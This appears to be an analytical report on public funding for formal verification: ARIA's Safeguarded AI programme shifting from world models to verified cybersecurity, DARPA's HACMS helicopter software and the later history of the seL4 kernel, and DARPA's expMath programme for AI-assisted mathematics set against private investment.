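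Eighty interviews are a good way to learn what a drug company worries about, and they should keep a team from missing something obvious. They are weaker evidence of demand, because an interview takes perhaps an hour of a supply-chain manager's time. Handing over shipment records would require a greater commitment, and letting the software place orders would require an even greater one. ARIA has published no measured saving from SAILS and has not named a partner that has put one of its systems into operation.

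Another team, led by Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker at the University of Oxford, works on AI that helps run business processes. They use PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in formal models. For example, if an AI system wrongly approves 2% of invoices and a human reviewer catches 90% of those mistakes, a model of the process would give an error rate of one invoice in 500. A real company's process may have dozens of steps, with loops and exceptions, so the calculation needs a computer.

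Such a model would be unusually easy to validate, because companies tend to keep electronic records of every invoice. A company with a million past cases can estimate the 2% very precisely. But the same records also show how many invoices went wrong, so the company may not need a formal model until it wants to change the process. The Oxford team planned to work with industry to apply its methods in practice, and whether companies need such a model would have to be settled there.

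### Cancelling an £18m competition

The programme changed course before the application teams could settle such questions, starting with the machine-learning area. In 2025 ARIA offered up to five teams small grants to write proposals for this area, covering one or two people on each team for three and a half months (ARIA, 2025). The winner would receive £18m to host all the work. ARIA wanted it to be a non-profit with high standards of security and governance, since the research could be dangerous if misused. Anyone could apply, and the deadline was 1 October 2025.

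In his interview with ARIA, published on 28 November, Dalrymple recalled that shortly before applications closed, he concluded he would probably select none of them. He mentioned this to Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible. The chief executive agreed in a single call, and the £18m went to tooling.

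As described earlier, Dalrymple stopped because he expected general-purpose AI to acquire most of the necessary skills soon anyway. If he was right, stopping was clearly the better choice. The five teams had spent at most about three person-years on their proposals, a small loss compared with £18m. Many funders would have felt obliged to choose a winner after inviting applications, and ARIA deserves credit for not doing so.

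### Losing a captive market

Early in 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of applications, so there would be no £8.4m call for work on physical systems. It let the existing projects run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress.

ARIA had launched the applications area partly to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. That plan assumed that developers might keep the riskiest AI off the open market. ARIA said it changed course because it now considered that assumption false, an explanation that had little to do with the teams' performance.

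The change probably weakened commercial demand too. Suppose a grid operator has costs of £500m a year. The best AI it can buy freely would cut them by 2%, while a more powerful system, available only inside a gatekeeper, would cut them by 6%. Accepting the gatekeeper and its formal model would therefore save the operator an extra £20m a year. Once anybody can buy the more powerful system without a gatekeeper, the operator can save that £20m without accepting one, and safety is the only remaining reason to pay for the proof. This is very close to the objection in the 2024 thesis.

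Governments might have created much more demand. Dalrymple had sketched a model of the AI race in which countries could rationally agree to use the most powerful AI only with quantitative safety guarantees. He estimated that the work had to take less than 15 years and deliver more than 5% of unrestricted AI's economic value along the way. Successful applications would have helped to show that the 5% was realistic, and an agreement could have made gatekeepers nearly compulsory. But by May 2026 Ammann considered a timely international consensus less likely, and she turned the programme towards making society more resilient.

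By then Ammann, who had helped to run the programme since before it began, was in charge, and Dalrymple had moved to a new role as technical advisor. ARIA did not change the tooling teams' contracts, funding or objectives. In November 2026, the team list on ARIA's programme page included neither Ammann nor any other programme director, without explanation.

Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, DARPA's programme on verified software, was due to take over as ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*. Her background suits the programme's new direction, but Dalrymple was already arguing for verified software in the November interview, before she arrived.

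### A firewall for a substation

Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent their instructions along dedicated wires. Many of those connections now use the internet, which gives attackers a way in.

Suppose a firewall at an electricity substation must pass on only commands that carry the control room's digital signature. A formal model of the firewall describes its inputs, memory and outputs. Engineers can derive most of this from the program's code and the chip's design. Testers can attack a copy of the firewall on a desk, so they don't have to wait five years for a fault to occur on a real network. Dalrymple gave faster feedback as one reason for the new focus.

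The firewall doesn't model what the commands do, though. An attacker who tricks an engineer into disconnecting the wrong power line will get a correctly signed command, and the firewall will pass it on. Proving that no permitted command can black out a city still requires a model of the grid. In its call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA excludes attacks that rely on deceiving people, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical side channels such as a chip's power use, and recommends other defences against them.

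Grid operators are potential customers under both plans, but they would have to do much less under the new one. They would install a firewall, which is a kind of equipment they already buy, whereas using an AI controller would require them to share their records, help build a model, and trust software to run part of the network.

### Eight projects and £22m

ARIA opened the cybersecurity call on 20 May 2026 with £20m. There was evidence for the threat it described. Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity, and Claude Mythos Preview had found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. A proof can rule out a whole class of such flaws at once, while defenders who repair them one by one must find each before an attacker does.

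Proofs about software have taken a great deal of labour, however. The best-known example is seL4, a verified kernel (the innermost part of an operating system). Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person-year. ARIA expected each team to have two to four people for 10 to 15 months. At seL4's rate, four people working for 15 months would verify about 1,700 lines. To verify a component of 50,000 lines, they would need to work about 29 times as fast.

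ARIA is betting that AI can provide that speed. It cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, on which AI systems wrote code and proved it correct for 82% of tasks in the Dafny language, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The benchmark supplied the specifications, and writing them is a hard part of the job. AI has improved a lot since then. To measure it better, ARIA is funding Galois to develop Metron, a benchmark meant to show where AI reasoning about code fails.

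Each team works in cycles of eight weeks. It spends six weeks building and proving something, a separate red team attacks the result for a week, and everybody then spends a week choosing the next target. Fifteen months is long enough for eight cycles. ARIA expects a team to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, so computing could take £1.6m of a £3m grant. If AI gets better at proofs halfway through, the team can choose a harder target for the next cycle, which is a sensible way to fund work on a technology that is changing so quickly.

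By November, ARIA had committed £22m to eight projects, an average of £2.75m each. According to ARIA, their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertised grants of £2.5m to £3.5m, with an application cut-off at the end of October.

The table compares the main sums ARIA announced before and after the change. It leaves out smaller awards, such as those to social scientists.

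| Area | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | £19.6m | £37.6m |
| Machine learning | £18.0m | None |
| First applications area | £13.8m | £5.4m |
| Cybersecurity | None | £22.0m |

The sums in the last column add up to £65m, but the programme's published budget is still £59m, so ARIA must have either spent less than announced in at least one area or found money elsewhere. Cybersecurity now has about four times as much as the energy, medicine and business projects.

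### Adaptation or drift

The change looks like a sensible adaptation if Safeguarded AI aims to reduce the dangers of AI. Attacks on software are getting easier now, while an AI controller for the national grid was always some years away. The UK government set up ARIA so that its programme directors could stop work when the evidence changed, and they did so here.

The change of course looks more like drift if the aim is to find out whether anybody will use formal models of the physical world. ARIA cancelled the second phase while the first was still running. No energy company or drug maker had turned down a finished system, so the cancellation is not evidence that they would have. The objection Dalrymple set out to disprove in 2024 has not been disproved, at least for physical systems.

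Progress in AI also explains less about this decision than about the £18m competition. If AI makes models cheaper to write, a team that has already interviewed 80 people in the drug industry can achieve more with the same grant. Such a team still needs a partner's data and patience, which the second phase could have helped to secure.

ARIA could probably have kept both, since the £8.4m was less than half of the £18m it saved by cancelling the machine-learning area. Instead it put all of the savings into tools, and then stopped recruiting the users who most needed the tools to be so general. A team verifying a firewall has little use for a language that can describe the temperature along a power cable or the chance of a lockdown. But Dalrymple also planned to extend the tools to software and hardware, so the cybersecurity teams may well use other parts.

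The strongest argument for the new direction is that software already has users. Browsers and firewalls have owners with budgets, and users who complain about failures, but far fewer of those owners want proofs. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann (2026) concedes that formal methods remain a tool for specialists and have never become standard in industry. She mainly blames their cost, which AI may reduce. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* is a little more cautious and says more advanced AI will probably remove many of the practical barriers, but not all.

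ARIA's own estimate of the benefits does little to show whether the projects are worth funding, because it starts from a figure so large that almost any project in the field would seem worthwhile. ARIA takes £5tn as the worldwide cost of cybercrime in 2020, attributes 30–40% of such losses to purely technical attacks, and concludes that a robust defence would be worth at least £1tn a year to the world. On that basis, eight projects that prevented one ten-thousandth of the losses for a single year would be worth £100m, more than four times their cost.

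A better test is whether somebody else would have paid. Google develops Android and has the money and a reason to protect it, so a grant for Android code may fund work that would have happened anyway. That is probably not true of a grant for a firewall used by small water companies. There is also a respectable public-goods argument for both grants, because the victims of an attack bear much of the cost and the companies that wrote the faulty software often don't.

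ARIA still has a demanding definition of success. Its call for proposals describes adoption by infrastructure operators and similar users as the programme's "ultimate test of success", and ARIA judges applicants partly on whether they can get their work deployed. It also maintains a network of these operators to help the teams with specifications, but members can give advice without promising to install anything. In the 2024 call, end users could at least lead a project themselves.

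### Physical systems after 2027

Ammann still intends to model the world. In her thesis, she plans to move from software to the hardware it runs on, then to devices and controllers, and eventually to energy, transport and medical systems. This order is reasonable because a proof about a grid controller is of little use if an attacker can rewrite the controller's software, and because a grid operator that has relied on a verified firewall for several years may be more willing to consider a verified controller.

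She also wants to make scientific models of epidemics, the climate and the economy more formal. In these fields she expects that the programme may have to settle for checking whether models are consistent, rather than whether systems behave correctly. If 5,000 patients go to hospital in an epidemic model but only 4,000 are admitted in a hospital model, a computer can detect the discrepancy. It cannot determine which number is right, but somebody who relies on both models would want to know that they disagree.

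The programme has little time left for any of this. Ammann leaves open whether to hold another call for applications in 2027. The cybersecurity call took about 15 weeks from its launch to the planned start of work. If ARIA opened a call for physical systems in January 2027 and moved equally fast, the teams would start in late April and have about eight months, too short to test a grid model through a full winter. ARIA would probably need more money as well.

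Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme ends. That depends on someone maintaining the tools, which ARIA has yet to arrange. The cybersecurity teams have an easier way to get their work maintained over the long term. They can try to get their proofs accepted into the software projects that own the code, whose developers could then rerun the proofs with every release. The models of drug supply chains will need a drug company that wants to maintain them.

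## DARPA's HACMS and what followed a successful demonstration

ARIA's cybersecurity teams hope to secure ordinary software the way DARPA secured a helicopter's. Between 2012 and 2017, DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) produced vehicle software that professional hackers could not break into, even during a flight. The programme had two big advantages over attempts to model hospitals or power grids: engineers can describe software exactly, and the US armed forces were a likely customer from the start. If a convincing demonstration is enough to create a lasting market for formal verification, HACMS should have created one.

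### Vehicles in pairs

HACMS had three 18-month phases. *The HACMS program* (2017), by Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who managed the programme, says that researchers worked on pairs of vehicles. Each pair had an open experimental vehicle that everyone could study and alter, and a military vehicle that only people connected with its owner could work on. The aircraft were a hobbyist's quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. The ground vehicles were a small robot and a heavy military truck. The aircraft project cost $18m over four and a half years, according to *SMACCM*, by Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind the seL4 kernel. The group worked on the project with Boeing, Rockwell Collins, Galois and the University of Minnesota.

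The HACMS arrangement was a clever way to involve users early. Researchers could make their mistakes on a cheap drone, and Boeing's engineers could then apply whatever worked to an aircraft they knew well. But because Boeing builds military helicopters and doesn't fly them in combat, its involvement could show that a supplier was able to use the tools but not that the armed forces would pay for them.

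DARPA also hired professional hackers as a Red Team and gave them six weeks with the unmodified vehicles and all the documentation and source code. They returned after each phase to test the new versions. In the first round they took over the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator and crashed the operator's computer. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the Red Team broke into Little Bird within an hour. Boeing's engineers had been confident that it was immune to such attacks, according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

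### Proving a little about a lot of code

By the end of the first phase, the quadcopter had roughly 100,000 lines of code, about 80,000 of them high-assurance. The team proved three things about it.

The software is memory safe, meaning it never reads or writes memory outside the areas set aside for it. Suppose a program reserves 16 characters for a message and an attacker sends 20. In C, which most vehicle software uses, the last four can overwrite whatever comes next in memory, and a skilled attacker can use this to take control. Galois designed a language called Ivory that doesn't allow such mistakes, and the team rewrote the flight software in it.

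The quadcopter also rejects any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials. If a valid message reaches the quadcopter, the motor controller will eventually act on it. This last guarantee doesn't stop an attacker from jamming the radio so that no message arrives. It also sets no deadline, so it would hold even if the quadcopter acted on a command to climb only after hitting a hill.

None of the three establishes that the quadcopter flies well, which helps explain how the team covered so much code in 16 months. The seL4 developers had proved something much stronger, that their kernel's code follows its specification exactly in every case. They estimated that proving this for about 10,000 lines took 11 person-years. At that rate, 80,000 lines would take 88. For most of the quadcopter's code, the HACMS team settled for ruling out the kinds of mistakes that attackers most often exploit.

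The new quadcopter could hold its height and direction but had only about 80% of the original's ability to navigate by GPS. The Red Team spent six weeks trying to break into it by radio and failed.

### An attack from inside the helicopter

Rewriting all the software on a military helicopter was impractical, so the second phase tested whether a small verified part could protect itself from the rest. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes how Boeing did this on Little Bird, which has a flight computer and a mission computer, which handles the radio and the camera. Boeing's engineers first put the old mission software, unchanged, into a sealed compartment on top of seL4. This added no security by itself, because an attacker who broke into one part of the software could still reach the rest. They then divided the software between several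 compartments, with only narrow channels between them, and rewrote the parts that handled commands and encryption. They left the camera software unchanged, although they expected it to have flaws.

The Red Team now started inside the camera's compartment, with full control over it. In one test, they wrecked the quadcopter's camera software during flight, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. They also failed to break out of the compartment on Little Bird, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

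In February 2017, Little Bird flew itself around the hills near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board (two pilots, according to DARPA). During the flight, malicious camera software and a virus on a USB stick attacked the mission computer. They disabled some subsystems but could not affect the safe operation of the aircraft.

The Red Team concluded in its final report that the vehicles resisted "most forms of attack" to a degree rare even in finished military systems. It found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the verified components. This is strong evidence because the attackers knew everything about the design. A failed six-week attack would mean much less without the proofs, since a seventh week might have succeeded. The proofs left the attackers looking mainly for mistakes in the assumptions, which they were strongly motivated to find.

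The demonstration did not prove the whole aircraft secure. Little Bird's flight computer ran an unverified commercial operating system, which the team accepted because the mission computer shielded it from the outside world. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their tools did not produce an overall proof of system security.

### Opening the parachute on the way up

HACMS assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers had no physical access to the vehicles, though later tests included malware planted by a maintenance worker or a camera supplier. Even a small error in such assumptions can matter. CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into processor instructions, has a proof of correctness. When other researchers tested many compilers with random programs, they found bugs in CompCert too, in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. They found none in the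 part that the proof covered, despite using six years of processor time.

A formal model of a processor is the closest thing in this work to a formal world model. Fisher and colleagues note that such models take a lot of labour to build but can benefit many applications, which is a small-scale version of the public-goods argument. Manufacturers' descriptions of hardware are often incomplete or wrong, according to a talk in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), so Trustworthy Systems derives its models from the design files of an open chip. Most models of the world are harder to get right because their subjects, such as cities, have no design files to work from.

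The HACMS team also assumed that an authorised user may give any command, including one that crashes the aircraft. Cofer and colleagues thought it would be a mistake to limit in advance what a legitimate user could do with a military drone. This is reasonable for an air force, but the proofs therefore do not cover whether a command is physically safe.

*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes how someone who has taken over a drone's control station can send harmful commands that are correctly formed and carry the right credentials. One such command opens the parachute while the drone is climbing. Others change how the drone tilts. PX4, a popular autopilot, lets the operator set the maximum tilting speed as high as 1,800 degrees a second, and the default is 220. When two other settings were high, 221 was enough to crash the drone. Software that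 checks each setting separately won't catch this, because the danger comes from the combination.

Amorim and colleagues combine seL4's compartments with a monitor that checks every command against extra rules, such as keeping the parachute closed while the drone climbs. Each rule is a small piece of a world model and has to come from someone who understands the aircraft. They built the system for simulated drones, so a real drone might need rules that nobody has thought of.

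HACMS did add one such rule in its last phase, when it gave both aircraft a verified geofence, which overrides other commands to keep an aircraft inside a permitted area. Suppose a helicopter flies at 40 metres a second and can slow down by 4 metres a second every second. It needs

40² / (2 × 4) = 200 metres

to stop. If a tailwind reduces its braking to 3 metres a second every second, it needs about 267 metres. A geofence that starts braking 200 metres from the boundary would then let the helicopter overshoot by 67 metres, even if its software did exactly what its specification required. Proving that the helicopter stays inside requires a model of the helicopter and the wind.

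### A kernel older than the programme

seL4, the most successful component of HACMS, predated the programme. Trustworthy Systems published its first proof of seL4 in 2009, when it was part of NICTA, an Australian research centre. According to Fisher and colleagues, the existence of seL4 and CompCert was crucial to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS. American money then paid for drivers, support for running older software in compartments, and tests on real aircraft.

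The group had already had mixed commercial results. It sold an earlier, unverified kernel to the chip company Qualcomm for a one-off fee and earned no royalties from the roughly 2 billion mobile devices that used the technology, as Sadler reports in *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped*. A company spun out of the group in 2006. General Dynamics, an American defence contractor, bought that company in 2012 and later closed its Australian office. seL4 became open source in July 2014.

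In April 2020 the developers of the seL4 kernel set up the seL4 Foundation to look after it. The founding members included four companies and two Australian research organisations, according to CSIRO's *seL4 developers create open source foundation*. John Launchbury, who had managed HACMS, joined the board. By then seL4 had a famous demonstration, an open licence, commercial users and an organisation to maintain it, which is most of what a public funder could hope for.

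A year later it lost its main sponsor. In May 2021 CSIRO, the Australian national research agency that had taken over the group in 2015, decided to disband it in a restructuring that affected up to 70 staff. CSIRO also moved its priorities towards AI. Its chief executive, Larry Marshall, told a Senate hearing that seL4 was mature and open-source, which made it "difficult to see an opportunity to build industry or to drive a national benefit".

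Marshall reasoned partly that seL4 is a public good, which is hard to build a company around. Many of the organisations that benefit from it are also American, so an agency that counts only benefits to its own country has little reason to fund it.

His other reason, that the technology was mature, was weaker. CSIRO had already given that reason in May, before the hearing, and Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's developers, had objected in *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done* (2021), a post on his blog microkerneldude, that important problems remained unsolved. The proofs did not cover multicore processors or secrets leaking through the timing of a program's actions. Trustworthy Systems is still working on the timing problem in 2026, and other researchers are still testing designs for a verified multicore kernel.

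The US Air Force was funding the group's work on timing, but CSIRO returned the money. The University of New South Wales (UNSW) took the group back and promised support until the end of 2021. The group has survived since, but Heiser's account shows that a single change of strategy in Canberra put at risk software that the US military was using in research and that companies were building into products.

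### Who uses seL4 now

The table shows some of the organisations that appear in the programme of the 2026 seL4 Summit, the kernel's annual conference.

| Organisation | Work | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Security Centre (UK) | Secure products and systems | Real deployments after ten years of work |
| Kry10 | Operating system based on seL4 | Building systems for government and commercial partners |
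| NIO, a Chinese carmaker | SkyOS, system software for vehicles | Product line |
| ABB | Protection and control of energy and transport systems | Evaluation |
| Trusted Science and Technology | Software for US Army ground vehicles | Proofs of concept |
| DornerWorks | Satellite software and a throwable robot | Development and demonstration |

This market is real but still small, and governments pay for a lot of it. Nine of the 26 talks come from the research group at UNSW. According to another talk, more than 275 million cars use QNX, a commercial kernel with a similar structure but without a comparable proof. Carmakers evidently want a kernel that keeps parts of a car's software separate, but most have got one without asking for a mathematical proof that it works.

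Companies also sell help with seL4. Proofcraft, founded by the leaders of the kernel's verification, offers commercial support, and DornerWorks helps customers build seL4 into products. Trustworthy Systems still offers such services where no suitable company does. A market with several sellers is healthier than one that depends on a university, though it isn't clear how much of the sellers' income comes from private customers.

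The quadcopter's own autopilot did less well than the seL4 kernel. Amorim and colleagues write that it has not been widely adopted despite its formal guarantees. Drone makers already had PX4 and ArduPilot, which have more features and many more users. seL4 can be used in cars, satellites and substations, so many more organisations had a reason to support it.

### DARPA as its own best customer

DARPA named HACMS the programme with the most impact ten years on. The agency has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving trucks, and its later programmes tackle many of the obstacles that remained after HACMS.

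Fisher and colleagues had advised developers not to verify existing code, because it is easier to write a program and its proof together. But most of the armed forces' code already exists, so DARPA funded work on protecting older software. Its SafeDocs programme dealt with parsers, the routines that read incoming files and messages. Attackers often exploit mistakes in parsers, and DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* links about 80% of known software vulnerabilities to them. SafeDocs researchers wrote exact descriptions of document formats and generated parsers from them automatically. Trustworthy Systems worked with DARPA again on another programme, CASE.

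The current programme, PROVERS, is building tools to help ordinary engineers design software that is easy to verify, and repair its proofs when the code changes. Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, leads the PROVERS project INSPECTA, which builds tools for seL4-based systems and applies them to one of the company's own mission systems. By 2026 the team was also developing AI agents that write models, code and tests, while people check that the specified properties are the right ones. Galois has used CN, a tool that matured during PROVERS, to verify an existing network driver for a system already in service. It verified the old driver instead of writing a new one because time and money were short.

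Collins, Galois and the seL4 researchers worked on HACMS and are still working with DARPA's tools a decade later. This continuity has kept the tools and the specialists together, and it fits GAO's finding that DARPA's sustained interest helps results reach users. It is weaker evidence of a market, because DARPA is still funding their work. DARPA reports that many of the tools have moved to the armed forces for "further maturation and operational use", but it also concedes that until recently formal verification was too complex to be widely adopted in the defence industry.

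### What a proof costs

Cost is the most obvious explanation for the slow uptake. The table uses figures that Fisher and colleagues collected. The person-years include time spent writing the code.

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 10,000 | 480,000 | 48 | 13 |
| CertiKOS, a research kernel | 2,000 | 18,500 | 9 | 1 |
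| RockSalt, a checker for browser code | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | Under 2 |

If a person-year costs $200,000, the 11 person-years that went into proving seL4 correct come to $2.2m, or $220 for each line. The developers also spent nine person-years on improving their tools, which would raise the figure to $400. (ARIA's higher estimate of 27 person-years presumably counts still more of the surrounding work.)

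A cost of $2.2m is high for code that one company uses in one product, but spread over 100 products it comes to only $22,000 each, so a widely used kernel is among the best things to verify. Klein and colleagues go further, arguing that developers can now build high-assurance systems on seL4 for less than traditional testing would cost. This may well be true for aircraft software, which would otherwise need exhaustive testing, but the alternative for most software is much cheaper. Heiser, who co-wrote that paper, said in 2021 that verified software still cost more to produce than "the usual buggy stuff", although he thought its lifetime cost was probably competitive already.

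Public money has already paid for seL4's proof, and anyone has been able to use the kernel for free since 2014, so the cost of proof cannot explain why more companies don't use it. The kernel isn't slow either. Passing a message took 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a related, unverified kernel. The open release works rather like a free trial that a funder might use to tell free riders from organisations with no interest. Twelve years later, some organisations use seL4, but far more still use something else.

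### Skills, blame and rules

Part of the reason is that a free kernel still takes skilled people to use. It comes without even basic features such as a file system, so somebody has to write or find them. A 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. Boeing's engineers managed without being experts, but they had help from the seL4 developers, which most companies don't have.

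Martin Dehnel-Wild, Kry10's chief scientist, largely blames researchers for the remaining obstacles. He says they promise too much, build tools that are painful to use, and stay in the laboratory instead of supporting customers. AI should help with the tools and the shortage of skills, but it cannot by itself give a company a reason to want a proof.

Many companies have little financial reason to verify their software because somebody else pays when it fails. Suppose a component has a 2% chance of a flaw that would cause $200m of damage, and a $2.2m proof would remove it. The expected damage is $4m, so the proof is worth buying. But if the company would have to pay only a tenth of the damage, its expected loss is $400,000, and the proof would cost more than it saves the company. Fisher and colleagues write that verification might become a very good investment if companies in certain industries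 had to pay for damage from faulty code. Carmakers already bear some of the cost. After two researchers took control of a Jeep on a motorway in 2015, the manufacturer had to recall 1.4 million vehicles.

The managers of HACMS hoped that military buyers would provide the missing incentive. If the buyers required proofs in contracts for new equipment, companies would have to learn how to produce them, and could then use the same skills for insulin pumps and pacemakers. Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that Congress used a defence authorisation act to direct the Department of Defense to study methods like those of HACMS. But studying the methods was a much smaller commitment than requiring them, and DARPA was still urging the department to act quickly several years later.

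A panel at the 2026 seL4 Summit described a deadlock in which companies won't invest in better tools without a market, the market won't grow unless regulators require proofs, and regulators won't require proofs until the tools are better. This seems the most convincing explanation for the slow uptake because it also accounts for the shortage of skills, since few engineers will spend years learning to write proofs that no customer asks for.

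A European law may ease the deadlock a little. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies fully from December 2027, sets security requirements for almost all products containing software. Companies that follow an official technical standard are presumed to comply. Early drafts of the standard for operating systems did not mention formal verification, so the maker of a verified kernel would also have had to run weaker checks, such as scanning the code for memory errors that a proof had already ruled out. June Andronick, who works for both Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation, proposed three additions to recognise proofs of correctness, integrity and confidentiality. The drafters have accepted all three, though the standard is not yet final.

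Andronick has a stake in the outcome, but her complaint was fair. The additions appear to do for operating systems roughly what DO-333 did for aircraft software. A carmaker that chose seL4 over QNX would then save on some compliance work, which could help offset the cost of writing the missing file system.

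## DARPA's expMath and whether public money adds to private investment

DARPA is still among the main buyers of proofs about software, but private funding now exceeds DARPA's in pure mathematics. Investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into companies that write machine-checked proofs, and the large AI developers have their own mathematics projects. In 2026 DARPA nevertheless began paying universities to build an AI "co-author" for mathematicians, in a programme called Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath). Showing that expMath adds to private investment requires more evidence than it did for HACMS, because no company was already spending heavily on verified helicopter software when DARPA funded HACMS.

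### Finding the missing lemma

Mathematicians usually prove a difficult theorem by first proving lemmas, which are smaller statements that together imply it. For example, the proof that there are infinitely many primes can use the lemma that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. Multiplying all the primes on any finite list and adding 1 gives a number that, by the lemma, has a prime factor. That factor can't be on the list, because dividing the number by any listed prime leaves a remainder of 1, so the list is incomplete. The lemma is also useful in many other proofs.

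DARPA's call for proposals, *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025), gives two main reasons why mathematics advances slowly: finding good lemmas takes a lot of trial and error, and proving them is slow and unreliable. For example, Andrew Wiles's original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a gap that took more than a year to fix.

Teams in the Automation area (TA1) build AI systems that split a theorem into lemmas, translate them into a proof language such as Lean, prove them, and translate the proofs back into ordinary mathematical English. Teams in the Evaluation area (TA2) test those systems every six months. No organisation can work in both areas, so no team tests its own system.

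DARPA suggested a test in which evaluators delete a lemma from a text, and the AI system has to work out what is missing, write it in a proof language, prove it and explain the proof. The texts range from introductory graduate textbooks to research papers, and have to cover partial differential equations, number theory and computational complexity. DARPA wants the systems to find and prove the right lemmas in 90% of problems, 100 times faster than a graduate student working by hand.

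The test is easy to mark because the answer is known. But an AI system may have seen the lemma during training, so the evaluators need lemmas that it hasn't seen. They also have to decide when a different lemma counts as equivalent. A system that found a shorter proof that didn't need the missing lemma might get no credit for it.

### Thirteen teams and a misdated kickoff

expMath lasts 36 months. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI* (2026) reports that DARPA selected 13 university-based teams in March 2026. According to HigherGov's *HR001126CE054* (2026), a record of the UCLA contract, the award is worth up to $5.05m, runs from 18 March 2026 to 18 March 2029, and came from a competition with 43 bids. The University of Maryland and MIT share $2.6m (Brachfeld (2026), in *UMD to Lead DARPA-Funded Effort to Accelerate Mathematical Discovery With AI*), and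 UC Irvine (2026) announced another $2.6m, shared with the University of Southern California. If these three awards are typical, the programme will cost about $44m, though DARPA has not published a total.

The expMath kickoff event almost certainly took place in March 2026. The programme page, DARPA's *expMath*, dates it to March 2025, which cannot be right. DARPA's *expMath Proposers Day* (2025) advertised an April 2025 meeting about a solicitation that was still "anticipated", and the agency issued it a week after that meeting. In February 2026 the programme's manager, Patrick Shafto, was still promising to announce the teams "imminently" (Shafto (2026), in *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*).

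More than 130 people attended, and the companies Harmonic, Axiom, Math Inc., Principia Labs and Logical Intelligence presented their technology or approach. The university teams therefore started work by hearing from companies already doing much of what DARPA had just hired the teams to do.

### What happened while DARPA was choosing

DARPA could fairly describe most AI work in mathematics as aimed at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, when it wrote the solicitation. That description was badly out of date by the time DARPA signed the UCLA contract eleven months later.

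By then Math Inc.'s AI system, Gauss, had helped produce a formal proof about packing spheres in higher dimensions, with about 200,000 lines of Lean (Math, Inc., *Completing the Formal Proof of Higher-Dimensional Sphere Packing*, 2026). In May a Google DeepMind system solved nine of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and checked the proofs in Lean, according to The Indian Express (*Google DeepMind claims AI progress*). The same month, *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) described how thousands of AI agents at Meta had turned 26 textbooks into 500,000 lines of Lean.

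AI systems also improved quickly on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best system solved about 5% of them in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, and that Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer separate good systems from better ones.

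OpenAI also announced a solution that month to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI wrote out its results in Lean, and that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted hours earlier about his progress with Levent Alpöge, which built on research begun by two other mathematicians. Academic mathematicians were evidently still producing ideas at the frontier.

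The companies also have far more money than the public programmes. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) gives the sums for Axiom and Harmonic. Georgia Tech's *Anton Leykin Awarded AI for Math Fund Grant* describes a grant fund for open tools. The US National Science Foundation's *Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics* records an award from the foundation.

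| Source of money | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Investors in Axiom | $200m | One company, valued at $1.6bn |
| Investors in Harmonic | $120m | One company |
| AI for Math Fund | $18m | 29 teams |
| DARPA | $10.2m | The three expMath teams with known awards |
| National Science Foundation | $6.6m | A new institute at Carnegie Mellon |

Those two private investments come to about seven times the likely cost of expMath. The table leaves out OpenAI, Google and Meta, which don't publish what they spend on mathematics.

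### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. They form 372 families of results, drawn from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave the model, according to Resident's *The Day Artificial Intelligence Challenged the Greatest Minds in Mathematics* (2026). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

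The three-hour figure may not include failed attempts. If the model spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, it used 12,000 hours in total, or about 32 hours for each family of results. That is still fast. A mathematician working 100 times slower would need 3,200 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work, and specialists have spent longer than that on many open problems.

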